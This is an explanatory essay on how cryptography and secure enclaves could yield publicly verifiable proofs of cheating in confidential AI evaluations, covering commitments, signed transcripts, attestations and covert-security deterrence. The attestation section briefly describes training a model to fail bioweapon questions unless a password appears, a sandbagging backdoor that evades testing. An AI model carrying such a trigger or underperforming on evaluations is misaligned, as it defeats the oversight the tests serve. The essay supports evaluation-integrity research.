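# Publicly verifiable proofs of cheating in confidential AI evaluations

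## The dispute between a hidden model, a hidden test and an outside judge

In a confidential AI evaluation, the developer keeps the model's weights secret and the evaluator keeps the test items secret. Anyone who had the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, could copy and run the model, and a developer who had seen the test items could train a model to answer them. If one side later accuses the other of cheating, an outside adjudicator, called "the judge" in cryptography papers, has to decide without seeing the weights or the items. A publicly verifiable proof of cheating is data that lets anyone, including the adjudicator, check that a named party broke the rules. The methods for making such proofs come from cryptography and secure hardware.

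In a hypothetical case, a company in one state has built a large language model, and a government institute in another state has written 1,000 test items on making biological weapons. The two states have agreed that the company may sell the model abroad only if it answers fewer than 200 of the items correctly. The company and the institute run the test together and record 120 correct answers, so the sale goes ahead. Four months later, the institute tries some of its items on the model that customers use. The model does far better, and the institute accuses the company of having submitted a weaker model for the test. The company replies that the institute must have swapped in easier items since. Either explanation would account for the institute's results. Both states appointed the panel that will judge the dispute, but the company's state will not let it see the model, and the institute's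 state will not let it see the test items.

The company in this case gains from a low score, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it would want a high one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that states may want to test each other's models, for instance to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. They name three difficulties, which are confirming that the right model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the test effective. The first two can lead one party to accuse the other.

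### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

No two states are known to have run such a test, but companies and institutes have run smaller ones using enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The chip also derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it, and uses this key to sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running in the enclave. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' keys, so an outsider can check that a genuine chip signed the attestation.

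Before uploading their secrets, two parties who distrust each other can then each inspect the software to check that it will release only the agreed result. They still have to assume that the chip maker and the cloud company will not collude against them.

In the first trial, in 2024, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, in place of one of its own. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

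Real secrets came two years later. On 27 August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had put its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through tests that it could not read. There were two runs:

- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered such matters as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
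- The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Each side submitted its material and approved the other's through PySyft, software provided by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. In the AVERI run, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs.

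The code was harder to handle than the data. Each side wants to read any code that will touch its secret, but that code may contain trade secrets. The design that Trask and colleagues propose lets a party black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This did not fully work in the AVERI run because Gemini depended on proprietary functions that the engineers could not replace in time, so some code was neither inspected nor checked against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evidence about the test depended on the company whose model was being tested. This was probably tolerable for partners who wanted the pilot to succeed, but it would be the first thing the company and the institute in the invented case fought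 over.

Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need several terabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, rates current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for models of that size. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists large efficiency gains as a precondition for testing frontier models this way.

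None of the accounts of these pilots (the joint technical report, DeepMind's and OpenMined's announcements, and the write-up of the 2024 trial) contains a procedure for disputes. The checks they describe all serve the participants during the run. Before uploading anything, each party asks the enclave for an attestation that includes a random number the party chose, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. In 2024 both parties also signed the code and shared a log of actions. But the software shut the enclave down as soon as it had delivered the results and removed whatever was left inside, which helps secrecy but makes the run harder to reconstruct months later.

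Commercial services that run models on users' private prompts have gone further in this respect. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs of attestations and code changes, which an auditor can use later to check what ran on a given day.

### What each side can accuse the other of

Five accusations seem to cover most of the ground. They differ in who holds the facts that would settle them.

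- *A different model was run.* The developer holds the facts, since only the developer knows which weights it loaded and which weights its customers now use. The evaluator can compare behaviour from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions emerging techniques that may detect significant changes to the weights in this way, but their limits are still poorly understood.
- *The agreed code was changed.* Both parties approved the code, so both know what should have run. What did run is on record in the attestation, if someone kept it. The exception is code that one side hid. Had AVERI suspected that Gemini's uninspected functions treated test prompts specially, only Google could have known.
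- *The score was misreported.* This depends on who received the outputs. In the AVERI run the evaluator graded them and the developer never saw them, so a developer who doubted the score would have had nothing to compare it with. PySyft also lets the parties agree to send the result to both.
- *The items were altered afterwards.* The evaluator holds the facts. A developer who never saw the items cannot tell whether the ones under discussion today are the ones its model answered, or whether someone has rewritten the answer key.
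- *A secret leaked.* If the items ended up in training data, the developer holds the facts, and the evaluator sees only a suspiciously good score. Leaks of this kind are common even without bad intent: Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models that one group of researchers examined. If the weights got out, the evaluator may hold the facts, but so may a thief, a cloud employee or a chip maker, and then neither party to the dispute has them.

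The accused usually holds the relevant facts, so the accuser cannot produce them, and the accused has an incentive to present a version that favors it. The remedy is to make each party commit to its secret before the test, in a form that it cannot change later and that reveals nothing about the secret in the meantime.

### Tools for fixing a secret in advance

The basic tool is the hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string under a sound hash function, or to recover an unpredictable file from its string. The attestations in the pilots contain hashes of the software.

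A commitment uses a hash to fix a secret. Before the test, the company sends the institute a hash of its weights. If the company later has to show the weights to someone, that person recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the original, so the company cannot substitute other weights. The institute learns nothing about the weights from the hash.

Small or guessable secrets need one more ingredient. Suppose that the institute commits to the score in the invented case by hashing it. The score is a whole number between 0 and 1,000, so anyone can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The institute therefore adds a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret until it opens the commitment, and hashes score and salt together:

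commitment = H(score, salt)

If the institute commits to 1,000 items with a single hash of the whole file, it has to show the whole file to open the commitment. A Merkle tree lets it open one item at a time. The institute hashes each item with its own salt, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits the institute to every item. To open one item, the institute shows that item, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level. A tree of 1,000 items has ten levels, so the institute shows only ten neighbouring hashes, and the other 999 items stay hidden.

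A commitment does not show who made it, so the parties also use digital signatures. Each party signs messages with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature on one message is not valid for another. The adjudicator also needs a public-key registry, which lists the owner of each public key. The parties have to agree on the registry before the test, or the accused can claim that the key belongs to someone else.

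The last tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secrets behind it. The institute could use one to prove that the model's recorded answers match the answer key it committed to on exactly 120 items, without revealing any of the items. Making such a proof requires the secret data itself, which cryptographers call the witness. The institute has no copy of the weights, so it cannot make a proof about what is in them. The company could, but would do so only if it wanted to or had to. The computation required is another obstacle. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving a model's computation has historically taken many orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years.

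### What a proof of cheating has to do

The outside judge's position leads to three requirements. Cryptographers define the first two precisely, as accountability and defamation-freeness, but informal versions are enough to show the difficulty.

1. The proof must convince outsiders. Someone who took no part in the test, and trusts neither party, must be able to check it from the data alone.
2. It must be impossible to frame the innocent. A party that followed the rules must be safe from a valid-looking proof against it, however dishonest its accuser.
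3. The proof must show neither secret. An institute that has to publish its items to win a case has lost the test, and a company that has to publish its weights to clear its name has lost the model.

It is fairly easy to meet any two of these three requirements: proving real cheating, protecting honest parties from being framed, and keeping the model and test secret. If both parties sign everything and a dispute opens all of it, the proof is convincing and nobody can be framed, but the secrets are revealed. If the adjudicator takes the accuser's word, the secrets are safe, but false accusations succeed as well as true ones. A system that never produces a proof frames nobody and leaks nothing, but it is useless to a party that has been cheated.

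### Why detection is easier than proof

Suppose the institute sent 50 of its items to the public version of the model and got 30 correct answers. At the official test's rate of 12%, it would have expected about six. Chance can't account for a gap that large, so the institute is right to be sure that something differs.

The institute is confident because it knows that the 50 items were among the original 1,000 and that it copied down the model's answers faithfully, but nobody else knows either of these things. The adjudicator has a list that the institute typed. It is not allowed to read the items, and it cannot tell a real answer from an invented one. Encrypting the connection does not help, because in the usual schemes both ends share the keys that protect the messages, so either end could have written a record that passes every check. The institute's evidence would look the same whether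 the company had cheated or the institute had made everything up. A proof has to be something that could exist only if the company had cheated.

Closing those gaps takes two preparations. A Merkle root from before the test would show that the 50 items already existed then, and the company's signature on each answer would show that the answers are real. Even then, the adjudicator would know only that the public model differs from the tested one, and the company might have openly improved the model in the months since the test. The difference would prove a breach only if the agreement required the company to sell the model it submitted and the company committed to that model's weights at the time. To discover the difference, the institute also had to send test items to the public service, which revealed them to the company in plain text.

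Some misconduct produces no signed message that could prove it. In the 2026 design, the host's one extra privilege is that it can switch the enclave off. If the institute were hosting and the machine shut down halfway through an unwelcome run, the company might be certain that the shutdown was deliberate, but the adjudicator would see only that the machine had stopped, which could also be an ordinary failure.

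## Signed transcripts and attested records

An unsigned transcript of the official test would not convince the panel, because the institute could have fabricated it. Asharov and Orlandi pointed out more generally in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that a party can always generate a fake transcript that outsiders cannot tell from a record of real cheating. They add that this is worst for the weaker party. If a citizen catches a powerful company cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else, the company loses only that citizen's trust.

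The company's signature on each answer removes that doubt, but a signature covers only the data the signer included. If that data leaves out the context, a dishonest party can reuse a genuine signature in a different context, where it means something else.

### What each signature has to cover

Asharov and Orlandi call it crucial to sign every message together with identifiers for the parties, the protocol run and the message type. Otherwise a cheater can combine signatures from different runs into a false certificate of cheating. In an evaluation, five fields would probably be enough.

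| Field | What a dishonest institute could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Names of both parties | Pass off an answer that the company signed for another evaluator as an answer to its own test |
| Session number | Mix in answers from a rehearsal in which the company ran a small stand-in model |
| Message number | Present the answer to item 17 as the answer to item 18 |
| Sender's role and type of message | Present a signed random number as a signed commitment |
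| Hash of all earlier messages | Put a different question in front of a real answer |

A signature on one type of message can be mistaken for a signature on another. Parties often ask each other to sign a fresh random number to show that they are really online. Random numbers and hashes look alike, since both can be strings of 256 bits. The institute could therefore hash the weights of some open model, send the hash as its "random number", and get the company to sign it. Without a label for the type of message, the panel would take the signature for the company's commitment to the open model.

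Engineers came close to an error of this kind in TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. Langley (2014) showed in *Signed messages should be prefixed with a NUL-terminated context string* that under a draft of TLS 1.3, an attacker could choose part of what a server signed, then pass the signature off as belonging to a different kind of message in TLS 1.2. The attack took many attempts, since it needed a random value that comes up about once in four billion connections, but Langley recommended that every signed message begin with a statement of its context. The final standard, IETF Corpus' *RFC 8446*, has the signer put 64 spaces, a phrase such as "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify" and a zero byte before the hash of the handshake.

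The underlying advice is older. Abadi and Needham wrote in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* that following a few informal principles would have prevented many published errors. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Security Protocols* gives the simple example of someone who signs the message "use this public key" without saying whose key it is. It recommends writing out in English what each message means, which makes such gaps easy to spot.

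The hash of earlier messages works as a chain. If mᵢ is the i-th message and H is the hash function, the parties compute

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

and the sender signs hᵢ along with the other fields. Each hash depends on the one before, so if anyone changes, drops or reorders an earlier message, every later signature fails. The chain also provides receipts. When the company signs its answer to item 17, the signature covers the item as well, so the company cannot later deny having received it. Only the last message lacks a receipt, because nobody replies to it.

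### Two statements that contradict each other

The simplest complete proof of cheating is a pair of statements, both signed by one party, that cannot both be true if the party followed the rules. Suppose the agreement allows one model per session, and the panel receives these two messages with the company's signature on each:

- Company to institute, session 7, message 1, commitment: the weights have the hash a41f…
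- Company to institute, session 7, message 2,003, result: the model with the hash 9c07… answered 120 of 1,000 items correctly.

The panel looks up the company's public key in the registry, checks both signatures, confirms that the session numbers match and compares the hashes. It needs neither the weights nor the items, and it learns only two hashes and a score. The institute could not have produced the pair without the company's private key, so it cannot frame an honest company that guards its key.

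In Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, the judge handles one accusation in much the same way but must do a small calculation. A party has signed a commitment c and later signs an opening, which consists of a value x and the randomness r used to make the commitment. The judge recomputes the commitment from x and r, and blames the signer if the result differs from c. This reveals x to the judge, so it only suits values that the protocol would have opened anyway.

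An honest company could also contradict itself by accident. The same weights saved in another file format, or rounded to fewer digits, have a different hash, so the agreement has to specify the exact file. A company might claim that someone stole its key and signed the second message, so the registry needs a rule on how quickly a party must report a stolen key and what happens to signatures made before the report.

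The bigger problem is that a careful cheater never signs a contradiction. It commits to a41f…, runs a weaker model and copies a41f… into the result. The two messages agree, so the panel sees nothing wrong. Catching this requires the second statement to come from a source the company does not control.

### Showing one message and hiding the rest

A signed transcript is awkward evidence if the institute has to hand over all of it. A Merkle tree lets the institute reveal only selected messages, as it does with test items, provided that both parties sign the tree's root at the end of the session. A session of 2,003 messages needs a tree of 11 levels. To prove how the model answered item 17, the institute shows the item and the answer, along with the salt and at most 11 neighbouring hashes for each, and keeps the other 2,001 messages hidden.

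Recent enclave designs combine these tools. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), each attestation covers a type tag, a random number from the verifier, and the values being attested, with a Merkle root for lists of items. The system hashes the model's weights once at startup and includes this hash in every later attestation, so a verifier can tell that the same model produced all the outputs.

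A party that chooses what to show can still mislead. The institute might open ten items that the model failed in the test and now answers well, and leave out forty where nothing changed. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves an AI agent's outputs are authentic, but acknowledges that whoever runs the agent can still pick which outputs to reveal. In a dispute, the panel could instead choose the message numbers at random after both parties have signed the root. The institute would lose the opened items as test material but keep the rest.

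### Ordinary web sessions leave no transferable record

The institute's suspicion began with the public version of the model, and a public service usually doesn't sign its answers. In TLS, the server signs only while setting up the connection. Under the IETF's TLS 1.3 standard, only keys shared by the server and the client protect the data that follows, and TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that this is not enough to convince a third party. So the institute might prove that it once connected to the company's server, but not what the server answered.

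TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that closes this gap by adding a third party, the notary, to the live session. The user and the notary each hold part of the session key and encrypt together using multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Neither can forge the server's replies alone. The notary sees only encrypted data. At the end it signs commitments to the session's contents, and the user can later reveal chosen passages and keep the rest secret. From the server's side, the connection looks like any other, though its timing might reveal the use of TLSNotary. The institute would therefore not need the company's cooperation.

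The notary has to take part during the session, so the institute would have to run its 50 queries again with one present. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a session without a notary to a screenshot of a bank balance. The article also points out that a notary could conspire with the user to invent a whole session, and that people who took no part cannot rule this out. One remedy is to require separate signatures from several independent notaries. In a dispute between states, a simpler remedy may be for the adjudicator to act as the notary. It would then rely on nobody else, and it would still not see the items.

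The extra data and delay are tolerable for a few dozen queries. TLSNotary expected that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, a user would have to upload about 39 megabytes for a 1-kilobyte request and a 100-kilobyte reply. Grigor and colleagues tested commercial models and found that a single message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary. In long conversations the user resends the whole history with each message, and the delay had grown to 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message. Test items are usually separate questions, so the single-message figure is the relevant one.

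The software supports only TLS 1.2. In its 2026 roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind the software, planned a production-ready version for the second half of the year and listed the work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

Even a flawless notarised record only shows that the company's server sent certain text. Grigor and colleagues assume that the remote service behaves as described, but here the company running the service is the one accused of cheating. If a reply names the model version, the company cannot later deny naming it, but a different model may have written the reply. Grigor and colleagues also note that someone could present an old proof as new or steal the notary's key.

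### Why signing every message is not enough

During the official test, both sides cooperate and could sign everything. Asharov and Orlandi give three reasons why this still falls short.

A cheater can stop before it signs anything incriminating. In their example, one party must be ready to answer either of two challenges but has prepared an answer to only one. The other party picks a challenge at random, and if the cheater can't answer it, the cheater stops replying. The same could happen in an evaluation if the company ran a weaker model on half of the items and the institute asked for a detailed record of one item chosen at random. If the company had processed that item honestly, it would send the record. If not, it could stop replying and blame a failed connection. This is called a detection-dependent abort, and it would leave the institute with a strong suspicion but no evidence of cheating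 in the transcript.

If the panel treated silence as guilt, a cut cable would convict an honest company, and the institute could cause the silence itself by refusing to accept replies. The known remedy is to make the company hand over its responses to every possible challenge, in a form that lets the institute open only the one it has chosen. The company never learns which one that was, so it must decide whether to risk being caught before it knows whether it will be. Asharov and Orlandi's version, signed oblivious transfer, also gives the institute a valid signature on whatever it opens.

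The published proof may also reveal the accuser's secret. Homomorphic encryption schemes allow computation on encrypted data. The institute could use one to send its test items encrypted under its own key, and the company would compute on them and sign the encrypted results. If the institute decrypts a result and finds that the company cheated, it holds a signed message that nobody else can read. To convince the panel, it has to publish its decryption key, which would also let the company decrypt the whole test.

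Finally, a dishonest accuser may be able to construct a false key that turns an innocent message into an incriminating one. The one-time pad, the simplest of all ciphers, shows how. The company encrypts a message m by combining it bit by bit with a shared random key k:

c = m ⊕ k

Here ⊕ gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. The company signs c. The institute then picks any incriminating message m′ of the same length, computes k′ = c ⊕ m′ and tells the panel that k′ was the key. The panel decrypts c with k′ and gets exactly m′. The company's signature on c is genuine, but the company never wrote m′. Most modern schemes are harder to abuse in this way, but the adjudicator should still accept a key only if it can check the key against a public key or a commitment that both parties signed beforehand.

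### Signatures made by a machine

An attestation is also a signature, but a chip makes it, using a key that neither party holds. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a typical attestation, which contains a hash of the program in the enclave, called a measurement, and a second hash that covers the program's input and output. The enclave hashes the weights it has actually loaded, so even a company that cheats carefully cannot run one model and copy the hash of another into the result.

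The fullest design for AI tests comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a fresh pair of keys and attests to both the image and its public key.
2. The developer and the evaluator check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the evaluator does the same with its test code and items.
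3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces one overall score.
4. It signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the code and the items, and publishes the result in a transparency log, a public list meant to make later changes visible.
5. When customers use the model later, another enclave loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log and refuses to continue if they differ. Each reply carries an attestation that ties the prompt and the answer to the tested model and its score.

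The last step would have settled the invented case. If the company had sold its model this way, each of the institute's 50 queries would have come back with signed evidence of whether the tested model had produced the answer. In the paper's other examples, a customer could take such a record to a regulator, and the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court after an accident.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and ran three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The prototype was slow because it had no access to a graphics processor. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second in the enclave and 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Moving from the graphics processor to a general-purpose one multiplied the cost per token by 21.7, and the enclave roughly doubled that, bringing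 it to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics processor. They expected the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves. The 2026 pilots ran on such hardware, so these costs are mainly of historical interest.

Their result on rounding matters more for disputes. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they rounded its weights to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version. Their design includes an attestation that one model is a rounded copy of another, so that a test of the copy can stand in for a test of the original. An adjudicator should be wary of this substitution when the outcome depends on a score threshold. The company in the invented case needed a low score, and rounding would have helped it get one without breaching the protocol.

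*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a record designed for disputes. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. It wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may appeal. For each proposal, the enclave produces an "attested evaluation bundle". This contains hashes of the original file, of a cleaned version without hidden text, of the complete input to the model and of the output. It also contains the output itself, the measurement of the model and rules, the chip's attestation and a timestamp from an independent authority. The enclave signs the bundle with a key that it creates for the session and that the attestation authenticates.

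An outsider can then make five checks:

1. The chip's signature leads back to the manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches the list of approved hashes, called the reference manifest.
3. The output matches its hash.
4. The hash of the original file matches the file that the applicant submitted.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is older than the dispute.

A confidential AI test would require two changes to the bundle. The adjudicator is not allowed to see the test items, so it would compare their hash with the evaluator's signed commitment instead of with a file. The bundle would also contain the score instead of the answers, since answers about biological weapons should not circulate. Bicakci gives no measurements but does address who keeps the manifest, the list of approved hashes. If the agency keeps it, the agency can decide what counts as the right model. Bicakci prefers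 an independent custodian, such as a regulator or an international standards body. Two states could instead both sign a manifest and deposit it with the adjudicator before the test.

### What an attestation leaves open

A matching hash shows that a particular program ran, but not what the program does. If the code is public, anyone can inspect it, build it and compute the expected hash. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that if the code is secret, an outsider can confirm only that something with a given hash is running, and has to trust whoever supplied the hash. AVERI accepted roughly this position in the 2026 pilot when it allowed Gemini's uninspected functions. Imamura proposes two more enclaves to reduce the problem. One attests that it built the program from certain source code, and the other runs automated checks on that source code and signs the results without revealing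 the code. The outsider then learns only what those checks can find.

Attestation also gives no evidence that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could. A developer could train a model to fail questions about biological weapons unless the prompt contains a password, commit to those weights and sell that same model, and every hash would match. A single attestation also doesn't show how many times the parties ran the test. If the developer hosts the machine, it could repeat the test until it gets a score it likes by chance, then leave the other runs unreported. If the parties agreed on numbered sessions in advance and logged each one before it started, any missing sessions would be visible.

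An attested record is then only as trustworthy as the root key, the manufacturer's key at the end of the chain of certificates. Amazon holds this key for Nitro Enclaves, and Intel holds it for its own equivalent. In the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues, one company designed the hardware, rented out the machine and vouched for the result. A domestic regulator may accept that, but two rival states probably would not, because the main makers of such chips are American. A state on bad terms with the United States has to consider that the American government might order a manufacturer to certify a false key, or obtain one without asking, and it cannot check whether this has happened.

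Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and Bicakci warns that such states may be able to forge attestations outright.

A forged attestation could clear a cheater, which is the usual worry, but it could also convict an innocent party. Suppose the company honestly committed to a41f… and ran that model. Someone working for the institute's state extracts the signing key from one chip and signs a statement that an enclave loaded 9c07… in session 7. The panel now has the contradiction described above, between a commitment the company really signed and a statement that a chip appears to have signed. The company can produce the real attestation, but the panel has no technical way to tell which of the two is genuine. The company could protect itself by guarding its own key when the evidence consisted only of its own signatures, but with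 attestation its safety depends on keys inside hardware it may never have handled.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. For a conviction, the adjudicator should require all the attestations to agree, since otherwise each additional maker would add another way to frame someone. This approach weakens secrecy, because the model and the test items would sit in several kinds of enclave, and breaking any one of them would expose both.

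A protection that takes fewer resources is for both parties to sign the measured hash of the model and an identifier for the chip before the enclave accepts the first item. A false attestation made months later would lack the company's signature. A company that had loaded the wrong model would have to either refuse to sign or sign the wrong model's hash. If it refused, the test would end before the institute had exposed any of its items.

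## What publicly verifiable covert security guarantees, and when it deters

The company and the institute could also run the test without an enclave by computing the score with multi-party computation, the technique behind TLSNotary. Neither would then have to trust a chip or its maker. The overhead depends on how much misbehaviour the protocol must withstand. Semi-honest security adds little overhead, but it protects the secrets only if both parties follow the protocol and do no more than study the messages they receive. Malicious security holds whatever the parties do, but adds far more overhead.

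In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described covert security, a middle course they had first presented in 2007. It is meant for parties that would cheat if they could get away with it but could not risk the embarrassment of being caught. They thought this described many businesses, and parties in many political and diplomatic settings. Covert security guarantees that the other side will notice each attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability ε, called the deterrence factor, but it doesn't stop a party from cheating.

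In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi added a certificate of cheating to covert security. A party that detects an attempt to cheat can show the certificate to outsiders. The extended notion is called publicly verifiable covert (PVC) security.

### What counts as cheating

Both definitions compare the real protocol with an imaginary one in which the parties give their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy third party that computes the result. A party cheats successfully if it does something that would be impossible in the imaginary protocol, such as reading one of the institute's items or choosing the score.

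Aumann and Lindell then allow a dishonest party to ask the imaginary third party for permission to cheat. In the strictest of their three versions, which Asharov and Orlandi adopt, the third party reports the attempt to the other side with probability ε, and the cheater learns nothing. Otherwise, it gives the cheater the other side's entire input and lets the cheater choose the result. A real protocol has covert security if no attack on it achieves more than this. In a weaker version, the cheater receives the input even when caught, which Aumann and Lindell liken to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

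The definition does not cover the main accusation in the invented case, that the company submitted a weaker model, because even the imaginary protocol lets a dishonest party submit any input. The agreed computation therefore has to check that the weights match the company's earlier commitment. The company would then have to break the protocol to pass off other weights, and would run the risk ε of being caught.

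### Blame and Judgement

Formally, PVC security is a property of a protocol, written π, together with two algorithms called Blame and Judgement. A party that detects cheating runs Blame on its view, which consists of its own input, its random choices and every message it received. The output is the certificate. Anyone can run Judgement on the certificate, and the answer is either the identity of the cheater or "none". Judgement needs nothing further from either party, so the institute could simply publish the certificate and let the panel check it. The definition has three conditions:

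1. *Simulatability with ε-deterrence.* The protocol has covert security with deterrence factor ε, even when it includes the step in which the victim sends out the certificate.
2. *Accountability.* When an honest party detects cheating, Judgement identifies the cheater from the certificate with probability above 1 − μ(n).
3. *Defamation-freeness.* Whatever a dishonest party tries, the probability that it produces a certificate from which Judgement names an honest party is below μ(n).

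Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and μ(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. Only the first condition involves ε, so a protocol may miss half of all attempts to cheat, but the chance of framing an honest party must be practically zero. The panel could therefore treat a valid certificate as conclusive evidence of cheating, provided that the accused kept its signing key safe, but should treat the absence of a certificate as much weaker evidence of honesty.

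None of the three conditions mentions the victim's secret. The secret is protected because the victim has to send the certificate to the cheater. Asharov and Orlandi reason that the cheater will see any published certificate anyway, and can combine it with everything it remembers from the session. The first condition then requires a simulator, an algorithm that can imitate everything the cheater sees, including the certificate, using only what the cheater would learn in the imaginary protocol. A cheater who fails in that protocol learns only that it has failed, so the simulator must be able to make up a realistic certificate without the institute's items. Such a certificate cannot reveal anything about the items. This doesn't make forgery possible, because the simulator works with messages that the cheater itself has signed.

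The definition protects only the honest party's input, so a certificate that the company cheated might reveal something about its weights. The two states would need to agree beforehand whether to accept that risk.

Asharov and Orlandi also observe that any protocol with malicious security already meets their definition, with ε practically equal to 1, although it never issues a certificate. Cheating cannot succeed, except with negligible probability, so a party can misbehave only by stopping. Blame never runs, and Judgement always returns "none". Certificates are therefore useful as a substitute for prevention when prevention is too inefficient.

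Stopping remains a problem because a party can always blame a crash. Under Aumann and Lindell's basic definitions, a party that halts midway may count as a cheater. They argue that an honest party can save its input and random choices to disk before it starts, and each incoming message before it replies, so it can resume after a crash. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an agreement between states could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. That seems the safer charge here, because the panel could find that the company had failed to resume within the agreed time without having to guess why.

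### How large ε has to be

Let Uh be what a party gains from running the protocol honestly, Uc what it gains from cheating successfully, and Uf what it gets if the other side catches it, with Uc > Uh > Uf. An attempt to cheat has the expected value

ε · Uf + (1 − ε) · Uc

Honesty pays better if this is less than Uh. Rearranging gives

ε > (Uc − Uh) / (Uc − Uf)

Publicity lowers Uf, the cheater's payoff from a failed attempt, so a smaller detection probability ε is enough to deter cheating. As an invented example, suppose honesty is worth 0 and successful cheating is worth 10. If only the other party learns of a failed attempt, the cheater loses one partner and Uf might be −5, so ε must exceed 10/15, or 2/3. If a certificate makes the attempt public and Uf is −90, ε only has to exceed 10/100, or 0.1.

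A larger ε costs more computation. Liu, Lai and colleagues, in *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the parties prepare λ copies of the computation, check all but one, and use the remaining copy for the real result. A cheater who tampers with one copy escapes only if nobody checks that copy, so

ε = (λ − 1) / λ

With private discovery, three copies give exactly 2/3, which leaves the cheater indifferent, so the parties need four. With public exposure they need two.

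Asharov and Orlandi expect even a small ε to discourage any attempt at cheating. This depends on what the cheater could gain. Suppose that the institute could steal weights worth 10,000 to its state, and that exposure still costs 90. Now ε has to exceed 10,000/10,090, or about 0.991, which takes 113 copies. Each copy covers the whole computation, so this would probably rule out the method for a large language model. When honesty is worth 0, the general rule is

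λ > 1 + Uc / |Uf|

The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the prize and shrinks as the penalty rises. If the penalty for exposure were more than 10,000, two copies would be enough again.

### What exposure costs a state

Nobody has measured Uf for a state, and Uc may be very large. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that spend billions of dollars to get around verification, and a state would be unlikely to spend that much for a small gain.

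*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution*, which draws on records of cyberattacks from 2000 to 2023, argues that governments can gradually shape what states regard as acceptable by publicly naming attackers. But norms that take years to form would do little to deter an early theft. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly.

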